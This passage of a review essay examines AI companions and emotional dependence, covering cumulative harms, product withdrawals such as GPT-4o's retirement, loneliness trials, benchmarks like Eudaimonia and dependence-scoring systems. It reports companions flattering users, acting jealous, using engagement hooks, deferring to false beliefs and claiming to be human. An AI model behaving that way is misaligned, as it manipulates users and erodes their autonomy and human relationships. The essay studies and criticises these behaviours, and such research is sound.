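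Ruth's choice to depend on the agent may itself be a product of the relationship. By week 13, when she says she is happy for the agent to decide, she has spent many evenings letting it interpret her feelings. Her satisfaction is also weak evidence that the arrangement is good for her. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the model that told them they were right, and Claude's users were more likely to approve of conversations that had the potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues note that this approval may partly reflect a real desire to defer, which their data cannot separate from a short-term liking for agreement.

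But this reply may prove too much, because every long relationship changes what people want. A man who has been married for 30 years may want to stay partly because of how the marriage has changed him, yet few people would conclude that his choice to stay isn't free. If a relationship's influence invalidated the choices people make within it, hardly any choice about a spouse or close friend would be free.

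The reply therefore has to depend on the kind of influence, and in particular on whether a relationship leaves people able to judge it or gradually removes that ability. If Ruth asked a good friend every evening whether to leave Owen, the friend would sooner or later tell her to make up her own mind, and might mention that she had been asking for weeks. If the agent agrees with whatever she says about Owen, and also agrees when she says how much she needs it, then her relationship with the agent has weakened the judgement she would need to assess that relationship.

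Ruth could test whether her dependence is her own choice by going a week without the agent, then considering whether she wants it back, and by describing the arrangement to someone who has no stake in it. She would also need to know that the agent has heard only her side and that its training may have rewarded agreement. If she then still wanted to rely on it, other people would have little reason to deny that the choice was hers, even if they thought it unwise. Her choice would carry less weight if she had never spent an evening without the agent since the trouble with Owen began.

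The free-choice objection is a strong argument against taking companions away from adults or treating attachment as a disorder, but a much weaker defence of how a provider designs its agent. Ruth's right to depend on an agent does not entitle the company to make her dependent, just as a patient's right to trust her doctor does not entitle the doctor to discourage second opinions. If the agent asked for Ruth's view before giving its own, she would be just as free to follow its advice.

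## Harms that build up over months, and what happens when the agent changes

Three months of her agent's replies may have left Ruth less able to judge her own relationship, though none of them was terrible. Other harms build up similarly, from exchanges that a reviewer would find acceptable individually. A user who has spent months with an agent can also lose it in a day if the provider changes or withdraws it.

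### How acceptable exchanges add up

Suppose a dyslexic man asks his agent to keep its messages short. It apologises and promises to be brief, but two days later it is sending five paragraphs at a time. He asks again and gets another apology. Neither a long message nor an apology is bad treatment by itself, but by the fourth round he has learned that asking makes no difference, and he may reasonably feel that the apologies were only a way to end the discussion.

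When an AI companion forgets something a user confided, it can spoil a conversation that was good at the time. For example, a woman might tell her companion about a miscarriage and receive a tender reply. Two months later, it cheerfully asks whether she has ever thought about having children. A new acquaintance could ask this without doing anything wrong, but the companion's question changes how she sees the earlier conversation, because she had taken its tenderness as a sign that it would remember.

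The effect of encouraging someone to stay at home adds up over months. Suppose a man gets two invitations a week and normally accepts half of them. Whenever he hesitates, his companion agrees that a quiet evening sounds nice, and he starts accepting 40%. Over six months he goes out about 21 times instead of 26. Nobody could tell from his chat history which five refusals were due to the companion, because he would have turned down many invitations anyway. The loss may also grow, because friends tend to stop inviting someone who keeps saying no.

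Nguyen and colleagues note that a single supportive reply may be appropriate, while a long run of replies that encourage someone to withdraw from other people can deepen overreliance. The agent's failure lies in the pattern of replies. A good friend would notice that someone had turned down four invitations in a row and tell them to accept the fifth. A companion that treats each evening's conversation separately will not do this.

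### From a companion's trait to a harm

In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) propose tracing such harms by starting with a trait of the companion, such as putting up with abuse, and drawing arrows back to its possible causes and forward to its possible effects. They use the same eight causes for every trait, including commercial incentives, short design cycles, training data that contains the behaviour, and objectives such as maximising engagement. The list of eleven harmful effects is also fixed, and ranges from wasted time and money to worse relationships with other people, loss of autonomy and death.

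Knox and colleagues count someone as harmed if they are worse off overall than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Under the second comparison, a companion can improve a lonely man's life and still harm him, if a better design would have given him the same comfort without sending him jealous messages.

Jealousy is part of what Knox and colleagues call high attachment anxiety. A companion with this trait acts needy and reacts badly when the user is away or mentions other people. Training for engagement could produce the trait, as it could produce pleas to stay, and so could training on fiction full of jealous lovers. Some users also ask for it, and Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". The user then sees friends less often to avoid a jealous reaction, and spends energy reassuring the companion. Over time he could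 lose friendships and some control over his own life. Knox and colleagues suggest that a well-designed companion would instead write something like "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back."

Each step in this chain needs its own test. To test the first, a developer could train two versions of a companion, one for engagement and one not, and compare how often each acts jealous. To test the last, researchers could randomly assign users to a companion that acts needy or one that acts relaxed and measure how often they go out with friends, though an ethics committee might object. The farewell experiments and Chen and Hiniker's interviews showed that companions do behave this way, but they did not measure whether users see less of their friends as a result.

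The other trait is what Knox and colleagues call vulnerability to product sunsetting. A provider can withdraw the companion, or update it so heavily that users feel they have lost it. Companies drop products that miss their revenue targets, and a companion that runs on a company's servers stops when the company stops paying for them. No established norm obliges the company to plan for this, and no technical standard lets users move a companion to another service. Users may then suffer grief and anxiety, and spend time and money trying to rescue the companion. If it had been supporting someone through a mental illness, its sudden loss could contribute to a death.

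Knox and colleagues present all of this as speculation, and they drew some of the traits from science fiction. The scheme also doesn't estimate how strong any causal link is, and with eight causes and eleven effects, it is easy to propose a plausible link between almost any cause and effect. It is mainly useful for making people specify the steps in between. The hypothesis about grief after an agent is withdrawn can at least be checked against some real events.

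### Three losses

In early 2023 Replika's provider temporarily suspended erotic role-play. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* reports that the provider also changed the underlying language model, and that users felt their partners had become less human. "They took away my best friend," one complained. Another told a Hong Kong newspaper that the relationship had been as real as his marriage. Shevlin, who collected these remarks from press reports, takes them as a sign that many users sincerely attribute a mind to their companions, but adds that researchers would need other measures to judge how deep the feelings are.

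Replika's unwanted sexual advances gave the provider a strong reason to act. It could have stopped those advances at once and still warned paying adults before removing a feature they had bought. It should also have explained the change of model separately, because people who used Replika only for friendship had no reason to expect a rule about erotic content to change its personality.

Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research on users of the companion app Soulmate when it shut down. The users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. These accounts show that the closure hurt some people, but not how many or for how long.

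No one can expect a failing company to run its servers forever, but it can warn users early and let them take their conversations and their companion's settings with them. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* recommends that developers be clear about how long an agent will last, make users' data portable, and accept a duty of care towards people who have invested emotionally or financially in it. Portability helps only partly, because a different model with the same history will reply somewhat differently.

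Users of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, lost access to it twice. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. The backlash was so severe that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). The retirement took effect in February, so users had at most a month's notice.

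Researchers studied the reaction mainly by reading what people wrote online. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared comments in Japanese and English just after the first switch. A Japanese user wrote, "I cried all morning," and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. Others complained that the new model reasoned badly. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who thought of GPT-4o as an individual no other model could replace. One had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said the model had saved them from anxiety and depression.

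People who were indifferent to the change had little reason to post, so these studies cannot show how common such grief was. The posts also do not establish that the new models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* tested that complaint and reports that the models' empathy had not changed. Users may still have lost something real, such as a familiar manner, that a test of empathy would not detect.

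The agent can also change in the middle of a conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* quotes a post, apparently from OpenAI, explaining that ChatGPT might switch to another model when a chat became sensitive or emotional. The other model may well have been safer, but a user who had just confided something painful could notice the change in tone and easily take it personally.

### What a decent ending would involve

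A provider may be right to replace an agent even if users grieve for the old one. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn one update of GPT-4o because, as Knox and colleagues recount, it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A model that people love may be bad for them, and their love makes it harder to remove. In an extreme version of this, which Knox and colleagues call the empathic shutdown problem, people may refuse to switch off a companion they feel for, even if they believe it is dangerous.

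A provider with good reasons to end an agent could still give users notice and run the old and new versions side by side for a while, so that users can say what they need to say and get used to the replacement. An urgent danger may rule out such an overlap, but wanting to save money usually doesn't.

Saying goodbye to a cold agent may also leave some users feeling worse. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing interest in the user. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Among those who said goodbye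 to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Knox and colleagues suggest giving a companion's story a natural ending. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, so children didn't have to see them die. This kind of ending suits a toy, and perhaps a character in a role-play. But if an adult's companion is disappearing because the company has run out of money, he should be told so. A made-up reason would deceive him about an important event in his life, just when he might need to decide what to save.

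### Do agents make people less lonely?

Shevlin notes that providers market companions as a remedy for loneliness, and some research supports this claim, including *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2026 paper by De Freitas and colleagues. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older adults who lived alone. The half who got an AI care robot improved in loneliness, isolation and depression relative to the other half. They said the robot kept them company and restored a routine to their days. However, a physical robot is rather different from a chatbot on a phone, and another robot in the review produced no significant improvement.

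*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, also a review, finds stronger evidence that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term. It calls the evidence that companions relieve loneliness "emerging". It also notes that researchers have documented dependence and withdrawal from other people in some groups, but have not measured either effect across the whole population.

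Recent randomised trials are less encouraging than De Freitas's title. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that compared a companion with word games. Kirk and colleagues compared relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic agent with a neutral one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid people to stop using AI.

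The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores typically vary. A drop of 0.10 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | 183 | 21 days | Daily chats with a companion, or word games | No overall effect on loneliness or human relationships |
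| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Model that seeks a relationship, or avoids one | Differences of 0.04 SD in social health and 0.00 SD in emotional health, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 US adults | 3 weeks | Sycophantic or neutral agent | Satisfaction with social interactions 0.20 SD lower with the sycophantic agent |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US users of ChatGPT | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI, or one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower with two weeks off |

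None of these trials found that an agent made people less lonely. But two of them varied the agent's manner, and the results given for those two compare one agent with another, so they don't show whether an agent is better than no agent. Ibrahim and colleagues also had a group that used no AI, but the drop in satisfaction is relative to the neutral agent. Word games were a tougher comparison than they might seem, because they were more habit-forming than the companion.

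Kirk and colleagues found that people could grow more attached to an agent while enjoying it less. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people who talked to these models felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were keener to have an AI companion in future. Over the month, 23% of all participants grew sadder at parting while liking the agent less. Talking about personal matters with a relationship-seeking model led to this pattern in about one extra person in every eleven.

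This pattern only loosely resembles addiction. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the model, and people feel much the same at the end of a holiday. Still, the pattern is a warning to developers who train agents on ratings of single conversations, because participants enjoyed a warm manner less over time than their first impressions suggested.

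Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that using AI can make people lonelier. During their two weeks off AI, participants also saw more people in person than the control group did (by 0.18 SD) and felt better supported (by 0.10 SD). Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely (by 0.16 SD). Their mood and general well-being did not change detectably.

Little of this was about companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants. When they could not ask it for a recipe or ideas about a project, some asked a relative or a colleague instead. Small requests like these are a form of contact between people, and an agent can replace that contact without acting as a friend.

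The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. All of them had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, which people who depend on it heavily might refuse. Before the end, 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of those who had two weeks off AI. The estimates held up when the researchers corrected for this, but such corrections work only if they account for why people left.

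The findings on benefit and harm may both be right, for different people. A robot may not replace any human contact for an 80-year-old who lives alone and has nobody to ask for a recipe, but an office worker who uses an agent may gradually stop talking to colleagues. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults that fits this idea. In that study, the link between companion use and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people. This is only an association, however, and the trials would need far more isolated participants to test the idea.

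### Why heavy use and loneliness go together

In a trial that OpenAI and MIT researchers published in 2025, participants who used a chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. This does not prove that heavy use makes people lonely, though the trial is often cited as proof, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot and conversation, so only those comparisons support causal conclusions.

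Lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot and more free time to do it. A divorce or a move to a new city could also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. The heaviest users could even be lonelier than everyone else while the agent is helping them, just as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't.

Longer studies help but do not settle the question. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. Those who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations suggests that someone whose engagement was one standard deviation above average would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people.

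The researchers measured engagement and time with other people in the same survey, so they could not tell which had changed first. A man who lost touch with his friends and then turned to a chatbot would look the same in the data as one who turned to a chatbot first. Also, 63% of the original participants did not return for the second survey, many because they had left the recruitment site.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study, linked feeling supported by chatbots to both less and more loneliness. Students who felt more supported at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. An anxious student might well turn to a chatbot because she dreads talking to her classmates.

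Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to stop using AI. The effect of stopping was larger for people who had had their accounts for longer, but it did not depend on how long they normally spent with AI each day. If more hours with AI simply caused more loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most from the break. One explanation is that long-standing users had come to ask AI more of the things they used to ask other people. If so, the number of hours would be a poor measure of the risk.

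### Getting used to an undemanding companion

People who get used to an agent that doesn't interrupt, get bored or need cheering up might become less patient with friends who do. Knox and colleagues worry in particular about agents that put up with abuse, since users may get into the habit of talking harshly and carry it into other conversations. They suggest that an agent could pause the conversation after an abusive exchange. They also think that an agent that likes users whatever they do could make ordinary disagreement harder for them to bear.

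These are also hypotheses, and there are reasons to doubt them. People already speak differently to dogs, toddlers and bank managers, and rarely mix up the styles. A shy person might also gain confidence from rehearsing a difficult conversation with an agent. It is unclear whether an agent that talks like a friend is similar enough to a friend for habits to transfer.

Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral agent, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic agent expected to need more effort to make that person understand (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD), so they might never raise it with that person.

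In the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic agent rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with others and felt no less understood by them, but they felt almost as well understood by the agent. They rated people only 0.13 points above the AI on this measure, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Their lower satisfaction may therefore come from comparing their friends with the agent rather than from any change in their friends.

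The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main prediction. They had also chosen topics where flattery was likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic agent did not increase how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that a flattering agent can slightly lower people's satisfaction with their social lives within three weeks, but it does not show that they treated anybody differently.

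Very little research examines how a user's relationship with a companion affects the people around them. *Living with AI Companions* points out that if a woman tells her companion about her day and then has nothing left to say to her husband, he has lost something too. The trials in the table rely on what users report about themselves, and a user who has become a worse listener may not notice. Researchers could ask each participant to name a friend or partner, and ask that person before and after the trial whether the participant listens, apologises and turns up when expected.

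## Turning standards of conduct into rules and tests

Before developers can train an agent on the standard "do not condescend", they have to write a rule, collect examples of replies that follow or break it, build a grader that applies it to new replies, and turn the grader's verdicts into a score. They need these steps because they have to judge thousands of replies, and people disagree about which ones are condescending.

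### From "do not condescend" to a score

A developer might want to prevent what happened to the nurse, who asked for the maximum dose of a painkiller and got three paragraphs on reading the label. The rule could be: "When a user has shown that they understand a subject, do not add explanations, warnings or praise they did not ask for, unless leaving something out could put someone in serious danger." The first clause lets the agent keep explaining things to beginners, and the last lets it warn people like the forager who asks how to cook a poisonous plant.

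The developer then needs examples to mark the boundary. If a user has said she is a nurse, a three-paragraph lecture on labels breaks the rule, while an answer that gives the dose and one sentence on the main danger follows it. Examples that look like violations but are acceptable are just as important, such as the same three paragraphs sent to a worried fifteen-year-old. Without them, a model may learn only that long answers are bad.

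The grader is usually another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to read every reply. It receives the conversation and the rule, and marks a violation only if the user had shown that she understood the subject and the agent still added unrequested material with no serious danger to justify it. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-step grader for deference, the habit of going along with whatever a user believes. It checks first whether the user said something questionable, and then whether the agent went along with it.

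Before trusting a grader, the developer has to compare its judgements with people's. When Huang and colleagues had pairs of people judge whether replies were flattering, the people in each pair agreed with each other 90% of the time, but the main grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them only 70% of the time. A grader for condescension would probably have similar trouble, since both judgements depend on how much praise or explanation a situation calls for.

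The score is the share of checks that the agent fails:

violation rate = violations ÷ checks

If the agent condescends in 45 of 150 conversations that give it the opportunity, its violation rate is 30%. To train the agent, the developer can have it write several replies to each message and reward those that the grader passes.

An agent could reduce its rate to zero by never explaining anything. The developer therefore needs a second set of conversations, in which users do need an explanation or a warning, and should report how often the agent fails to give one. A change that halves the first rate but doubles the second may make the agent worse.

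### Respectful conversations and good relationships

The rule about condescension comes from the duties of respect that Alberts and colleagues proposed, which concern how an agent treats a person in a single exchange. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies a standard to the relationship as a whole. Alberts and Keeling worked on both papers, so the two standards have much in common, but they can lead to different conclusions.

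Manzini and colleagues take four values from ethical writing about human relationships:

- **Benefit.** There is a presumption against a relationship that never benefits the person, or whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits.
- **Flourishing.** The relationship should leave room for people to develop into who they want to be, which takes longer to judge than benefit.
- **Autonomy.** People should be able to consent, which requires the capacity to decide, freedom from control by others, and enough information.
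- **Care.** Whoever has more power should be attentive to the other's needs and try to meet them.

They intend these as minimum requirements and leave people free to decide what else they want from an agent. They also accept that an agent without feelings can only simulate care. Care as a value still applies to developers, who have power over users and can respond to their needs or exploit them.

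Suppose Piotr, a retired engineer, talks to an agent about old films every evening. It remembers what he likes, argues with him about directors and never talks down to him. He told it in the first week that he did not want advice about joining clubs. Six months later he has stopped seeing his former colleagues, and he seems content.

The agent has met its duties of respect toward him. Bringing up clubs again would ignore his clear request and imply that he cannot run his own life. Manzini and colleagues' standard gives more cause for concern, because six months of courtesy could count against the relationship. They worry that people may retreat into relationships with agents that make no demands, and miss things that matter to them in the long term. They ask whether agents should sometimes challenge what users currently want for the sake of their longer-term interests.

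Their standard gives the agent a reason to speak up, but the duties of respect give it a reason not to. They do not conclude that the agent must intervene. They say that users have no obligation to use an agent for self-improvement, and they include autonomy among their four values.

The agent should base its decision on what Piotr has said about his own aims. If he mentioned in March that he missed his colleagues, the agent can remind him of that in June without imposing anything on him. If he has never said anything like that, the agent should leave him alone, because it would be relying only on its provider's idea of a good retirement.

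The two standards also need different tests. A grader can judge respect from a conversation and its history, but can't tell from them whether Piotr would have been happier with more company. To find out, researchers would have to follow people like him for months and compare them with similar people who had a different agent or none. This tempts developers to write rules only for what a grader can see.

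### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026), the Spec puts users' benefit ahead of revenue and of time on the site that does them no good. This directly addresses the worry about training models for engagement, although outsiders cannot easily check what a company optimises for.

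OpenAI revised the Spec in February 2025, partly to deal with flattery. The model should act as a "firm sounding board" and not as "a sponge that doles out praise", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI placed this version in the public domain so that other developers could adopt its rules, and published early results on how well its own models followed them (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

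Two months later, an update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' own rules, uses this episode to show how far a model's behaviour can depart from a published rule. The Spec includes examples of replies that comply and replies that don't, but these help only if the company turns them into tests and delays a release that fails.

OpenAI addressed emotional reliance in October 2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the company defined it as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. When the model recognises such signs, it should encourage the user to contact people they know and to seek professional help. OpenAI said it would expect the same of future models. That month's revision of the Spec also warns against language that could contribute to a user's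 isolation.

Based on its own evaluations and clinicians' reviews, the company reported that its new default model fell short of the desired behaviour in 65% to 80% fewer replies than earlier versions did. A relative reduction does not show how many bad replies remain, and fewer bad replies do not necessarily mean that users rely on the model less.

Anthropic published its equivalent document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. It tells Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, much as Frankfurt's account of autonomy would suggest. Claude may give emotional support but should also help the person find support elsewhere.

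The two companies therefore agree on most of what an agent should avoid. The constitution's test of reflection is harder to grade than OpenAI's list of signs, because a grader would have to guess what a person would think after considering the matter. But someone who has thought carefully about how much she uses an agent, and is happy with it, may still show the signs on OpenAI's list.

### Testing models on what people really write

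Huang and colleagues released the first version of Eudaimonia in May 2026, with results for 22 models. The current version covers 26, including four from September. They based Eudaimonia on a design code they developed with psychologists, trust-and-safety staff at AI companies, and lawyers involved in cases where young users had died by suicide or become sexually involved with chatbots.

The code has three principles. A chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other, and avoid prolonging conversations beyond what the user wants. The benchmark tests nine requirements that a grader can judge from a single reply. They forbid an agent to:

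- imitate human speech with slang or hesitation
- speak as one of "us humans"
- fail to disclose that it is an AI when a user treats it as a person
- invent a personal life
- claim or imply emotions
- defer to questionable beliefs
- flatter
- present itself as a substitute for other people
- use hooks to keep the user talking

The researchers took their test messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They filtered 1.4 million English messages, first with an inexpensive model and then with stronger ones, and kept 322 opening messages that had led to violations. Language models then rewrote other real messages to make violations more likely while preserving the topic and tone, which added 647 messages. Seven people who tried to tell the rewritten messages from real ones were right 29% of the time, which is worse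 than guessing.

Each model answered all 969 messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies on 3,147 checks. Huang and colleagues also tested 16 models on 229 real conversations, each two to five exchanges long, which they have kept private. In these conversations, a model fails a check if any of its replies breaks the rule. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Violation rate, first reply | Violation rate, longer conversations |
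|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.6% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.9% | 68.5% |
| Grok 3 | 67.3% | Not tested |

Grok went from the worst rate to the best in 19 months, so developers can change this behaviour quickly. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out after the opening messages became public, so their developers could have trained on those messages. But these two models also did best on the private conversations, which suggests the improvement is real.

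Better general ability does not seem to produce better conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored higher than Grok 4.7 on a general intelligence index but broke more of the rules. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more room to reason before answering made almost no difference to its conduct. Across all 26 models, the most common violations were failing to disclose that they were AIs and presenting themselves as substitutes for other people, each of which occurred in 63% of the relevant checks. Flattery was next, at 54%.

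These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected messages that had already led ChatGPT or another older model to break a rule. The rates also depend on the grader: GPT-5.4 flagged engagement hooks in 79% of the relevant replies, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged them in 49%. The ranking of models hardly changed with the grader, so the benchmark is much better at comparing models than at measuring how often any of them breaks a rule. Individual verdicts are less stable than the ranking, and 22% of them changed when the researchers reworded 18 messages without changing their meaning.

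The benchmark also reveals little about companion apps. The models answered without any instructions from a provider, whereas a companion app usually gives its model a name and a personality. Most of the graders excuse a behaviour if the user has asked for a companion or a role-play. This exception is reasonable for adults who know what they want, but many of the people likely to become attached make the same requests.

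A good result would not show that a model treats people with respect either, because none of the nine requirements covers condescension. A model could pass every check and still lecture the nurse. It could also break a rule without insulting anybody, for example by writing "we humans".

### Patterns that no single reply contains

A test of first replies can at least help predict later ones. Huang and colleagues continued 270 of the conversations for three more exchanges, with a language model playing the user. Models later broke a rule in 82% of the cases where their first reply had broken it, and in 46% of the cases where their first reply had been acceptable.

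Even these longer tests cover only one conversation. Ruth's deference to her agent developed over three months of evening conversations, so a grader that read the replies one at a time might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise the user's side of such patterns. They used three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, to check separately for each of the study's 14 overreliance behaviours. They gave the models a user's message with up to five messages before and five after, then compared the models' answers with labels that people had agreed on.

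They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the flagged messages really show the behaviour) with recall (how many of the messages that show it the model flags):

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A detector counted as satisfactory if it scored at least 0.70 on messages that showed the behaviour, and if the average of that score and its score on the other messages was at least 0.80. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one combination of model and prompting method met this standard. Detection was particularly good, at 0.93, for users letting the agent settle emotional questions.

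The models never detected the other two behaviours, compulsively returning to the app and saying that one no longer needs to talk to others. Both were very rare in the data, with one and five examples respectively. Compulsive return may also be hard to spot in any short extract, because the evidence is when and how often someone opens the app. Providers have those records, but the models were given only text.

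The scores would be lower in normal use, because the tests contained one message with the behaviour for every four without it, and the behaviour is much rarer in real conversations. In the donated chats, 87 of 12,726 user messages let the agent settle an emotional question. A detector with 93% precision and recall in the test would wrongly flag about 1.75% of messages without the behaviour. Applied to all the chats, it would find 81 of the 87 messages and raise about 220 false alarms. The real number of false alarms would probably be lower, since the researchers chose half of the messages without the behaviour to be easily confused with it. A live system would also have to decide without seeing the next five messages.

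False alarms matter less if the system waits for a pattern before responding. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to behaviours that recur and combine, with stronger responses as the signs accumulate. A single flagged message might not change the agent's behaviour. Flags on ten evenings in a fortnight might lead the agent to ask for the user's view before giving advice. If the user also showed signs of distress, the agent might mention the pattern openly. A provider would need to test these thresholds on people, because nobody yet knows which patterns precede harm.

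Developers could also test how an agent behaves in a long relationship. They could load its memory with one of two histories, one in which a user has occasionally asked for advice and one in which she has deferred to the agent every day, and then send it the same question in each case. If the replies are the same, the agent is not adjusting to how much the user defers to it.

### Training an agent to support without creating dependence

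Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried to build such considerations into how an agent chooses its words. They started with a small language model and trained four graders, which score a reply for autonomy support, dependency risk, coercion risk and supportiveness. They combined the scores into one number:

*U* = autonomy − dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

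Coercion has the largest weight, so pressuring the user lowers a reply's *U* the most. For each user message, the system produces five candidate replies, rejects any that seem too risky, and sends the remaining one with the highest *U*. It also estimates how vulnerable the user is from a record of their goals, boundaries and stresses. If the estimate is high, the system writes one of the candidates with less randomness and allows less risk.

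This mostly changes which reply the agent sends, without retraining the model. For comparison, Manir and Oates trained another version on pairs of replies to prefer the one with the higher *U*. They tested the systems on 200 artificial conversations, including some in which users sought constant reassurance or had set boundaries that the agent should remember.

| System | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | *U* |
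|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.79 | 2.33 | 2.05 | 3.62 | 0.16 |
| Training on pairs of replies | 3.79 | 2.30 | 1.93 | 3.61 | 0.34 |
| Choosing the best candidate | 3.81 | 2.30 | 1.89 | 3.62 | 0.41 |

Choosing the best candidate improved *U* by 0.25 without making the agent less supportive. But about 0.20 of that gain came from the agent being less coercive, and only 0.03 from it encouraging less dependence.

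The same graders chose the replies and marked the results, which would tend to raise the system's scores, so independent judges have to confirm the improvement. Only one person judged the replies independently, comparing 24 pairs and preferring the new system's reply in 14, which could easily be chance. Manir and Oates have not tried the full system on real conversations. Their work shows how to turn dependence into a number that a system can act on, but it is not evidence that any user became less dependent.

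### What an agent should remember

The companion would have had to store the fact that the woman had miscarried, one of the most private facts about her life, to avoid asking her about having children. Storing an instruction such as "do not bring up children unless she does" instead would record less detail, but anyone who read it could guess the reason.

Records of this kind can help or harm users. Manir and Oates use their estimate of vulnerability to make an agent more careful, but a company could use the same estimate to find when a user is most likely to buy something. Huang and colleagues similarly warn that their benchmark's labels could help someone make a model more engaging. A provider that records what hurts people should therefore keep those records away from advertising and sales, and let users see and delete them.

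Consent is difficult to get in advance. Manzini and colleagues point out that people often accept terms of service without reading them, and that new users cannot foresee everything they will later use an agent for. An agent could instead ask whether to remember something when the user mentions it. If a user describes a miscarriage, though, asking immediately would be clumsy, so the agent could respond to her first and ask at the end of the conversation.

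Detecting overreliance requires even more information, because a system has to follow someone's conversations for weeks. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own computers so that no outside company would receive the donated chats. A provider already holds its users' chats, but it can still limit what it derives from them. For example, it could count how often a user defers to the agent without keeping a list of her worries, and delete the count after a few months.

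### Warmth and accuracy

Developers often train agents to be warm because users like it, but warmth can make an agent less reliable. In an experiment published in 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to write more warmly and empathetically. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks that included medical advice and questions about conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users sounded sad.

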